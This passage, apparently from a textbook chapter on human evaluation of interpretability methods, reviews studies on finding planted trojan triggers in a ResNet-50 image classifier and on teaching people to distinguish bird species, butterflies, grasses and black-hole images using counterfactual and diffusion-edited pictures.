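Every attribute in Two4Two was visible in the sorted grid. A fault that appears only when an unusual object is in the picture may not show up in any photograph the auditor has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether generated images can reveal such faults. They used a ResNet-50 with 12 planted faults, each of which made the network give a particular wrong label when it encountered a trigger. There were three kinds of trigger, with four examples of each:

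- **Patches**, such as a smiley face anywhere in the picture, which made the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles**, such as a picture redrawn with the texture of jelly beans.
- **Ordinary objects**, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

The patches and styles worked in 82% to 100% of test images, but the objects worked in only 31% to 43%. Some patches and styles worked on only one class, such as a strawberry that made the classifier label a red wolf as a goose.

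Nine methods each produced ten pictures per fault. Four of them made preferred inputs, either for the wrong label or for internal units that raised that label's score. Most of the others generated patches that made the network give the wrong label when pasted into other photographs. One method, SNAFUE, instead searched a large collection of real images for patches with this effect.

A different group of 100 people judged the pictures from each of nine methods, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants. For each fault, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No group answered without seeing pictures, so the study didn't measure how often people would choose correctly without them.

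With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 49% of the time, far more often than by guessing. Of the single methods, patches made with an image generator and patches found by SNAFUE worked best. Preferred inputs made with the Fourier method failed, and no method worked for the style triggers. If people only guessed on the four style triggers, 49% overall would mean about 67% on the other eight. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best result, but the improvement was not significant.

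Pictures for internal units were less useful than pictures for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many units together, and that each unit also responds to unrelated things. A picture that maximises the "cicada" score may also miss the trigger, showing wings and legs instead of a fork. A team in a later competition found that maximising the class score tended to produce ordinary features of the class, which hid the triggers.

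*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team's pictures beat the 49% record, although style triggers remained difficult. The teams also had to identify four secret triggers by any method, and two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two used a list of words instead of pictures. Both compared the faulty network with a normal one to see what the fault had changed, but an auditor rarely has a fault-free copy.

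Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. The 2023 paper points out that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, and its participants could choose from a list that always contained the right answer. Two4Two's participants also had a list, but the dermatologists in the audit described earlier had to put what they saw into their own words.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

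Explanations could also teach people the distinctions a classifier has learned. Trained networks are much better than most people at telling bird species apart, so Goyal and colleagues tested whether their region-swap counterfactuals could teach people some of this skill.

In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two species, called Alpha and Bravo, from nine practice photographs. An example of each species stayed on the screen during practice. After a wrong answer, one group was told only that the answer was wrong. Another also saw a GradCAM heatmap of the region that mattered most for the predicted species, and a third saw the regions that the counterfactual method would exchange between the two birds. Everyone then labelled five new photographs from memory.

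The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed about six sessions each on average. They labelled 78.8% of the test photographs correctly with counterfactuals, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% with neither. This is weak evidence that counterfactuals help, because their advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and their advantage over heatmaps only at 51%. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without explanations. That difference is larger, but the group was too small for the result to be conclusive.

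Participants saw an explanation only when they made a mistake during practice. Those who already did well saw few of them, so the study may underestimate how much people can learn from the explanations.

### Butterflies and black holes

Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, found much larger improvements with generated images. Their method, DIFFusion, edits a picture by changing its CLIP embedding $c$:

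$$\hat{c} = c + \omega\,(\bar{c}_{\text{target}} - \bar{c}_{\text{source}})$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{source}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{target}}$ are the average embeddings of the two classes, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the edit. If the averages were (0.6, 0.8) for monarch butterflies and (0.8, 0.6) for viceroys, an edit from monarch to viceroy with $\omega = 2$ would add (0.4, −0.4) to the embedding. A diffusion model then makes a picture from the new embedding. It reuses noise patterns extracted from the original photograph, so the picture keeps the photograph's pose and most of its details.

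The method doesn't need matching pairs of pictures or a description of how the classes differ. This is useful for one of the study's tasks, telling apart simulated images of black holes from two physical models, MAD and SANE. According to Chiquier and colleagues, experts had no established list of visible differences between the two. The edited images suggested that SANE images have more uniform wisps and a less prominent ring of light.

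Three groups of ten students each studied for three minutes. One group looked only at labelled images of both classes. The other two looked at these for one minute, then watched videos for two minutes in which real images turned into edited ones. The edits came from DIFFusion for one of these groups and from the best competing method for the other. All participants then labelled 50 images, half from each class. The table gives the average score and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between participants.

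| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% ± 13.7 | 61.6% ± 22.8 |
| Competing method | 77.2% ± 11.5 | 62.8% ± 16.8 |
| DIFFusion | 90.8% ± 4.8 | 87.8% ± 10.4 |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled images was significant for both black holes (p = 0.016) and butterflies (p = 0.004), and the published averages and standard deviations agree with these values. The group that saw videos from the competing method learned no more than the group that saw only labelled images, so watching videos does not explain the advantage. But the groups were small, and because the test immediately followed the three minutes of study, we don't know how long the improvement lasts.

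Students can also learn the wrong difference from DIFFusion's edits. Squirreltail grass grows in dry places and Canada wild rye in humid ones. When Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of one grass to look like the other, the background changed more than the plant. A student might learn to recognise the habitat rather than the plant and still do well on test photographs from the same collection.

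### Learning the species and understanding the classifier

These teaching experiments scored people against the true class, so a high score doesn't show that they understood a classifier. DIFFusion is an especially clear example because it calculates its edits from class averages, without using any classifier's gradients or scores. The experiment used classifiers only to check the edits, and participants saw only edits that changed the predicted class. People learned to recognise butterflies very well from these pictures, but the pictures were not designed to explain how a classifier recognises them.

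Goyal and colleagues derived their explanations from a classifier, but the same objection applies. Suppose the classifier distinguishes two bird species mainly by the background, and an explanation draws attention to the beak. A student who learns to compare beaks will do well on the test but misunderstand how the classifier distinguishes the species.

Asking people to predict the classifier's labels instead of the true species is not enough to fix this. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, someone who knows the species perfectly and nothing about the classifier will predict 95% of its labels correctly. Testing people only on photographs that the classifier gets wrong would also be misleading. With two species, the same person would score 0% and someone who guessed at random would score 50%, although neither knows anything about the classifier.

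A better control uses two classifiers that rely on different features. Classifier A might separate monarchs from viceroys by the pattern on their wings, and classifier B by the plants in the background. One group studies explanations of A, and another studies explanations of B made with the same method. Both groups then see photographs that A and B label differently, and predict the label the classifier they studied would give.

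If 75% of the first group's answers match A's labels, but only 45% of the second group's do, the 30-percentage-point difference reflects what the explanations taught people about the particular classifier. People who guess would produce no difference on average. Neither would people who learned the species but nothing about the classifiers, because both groups would give the same answers.
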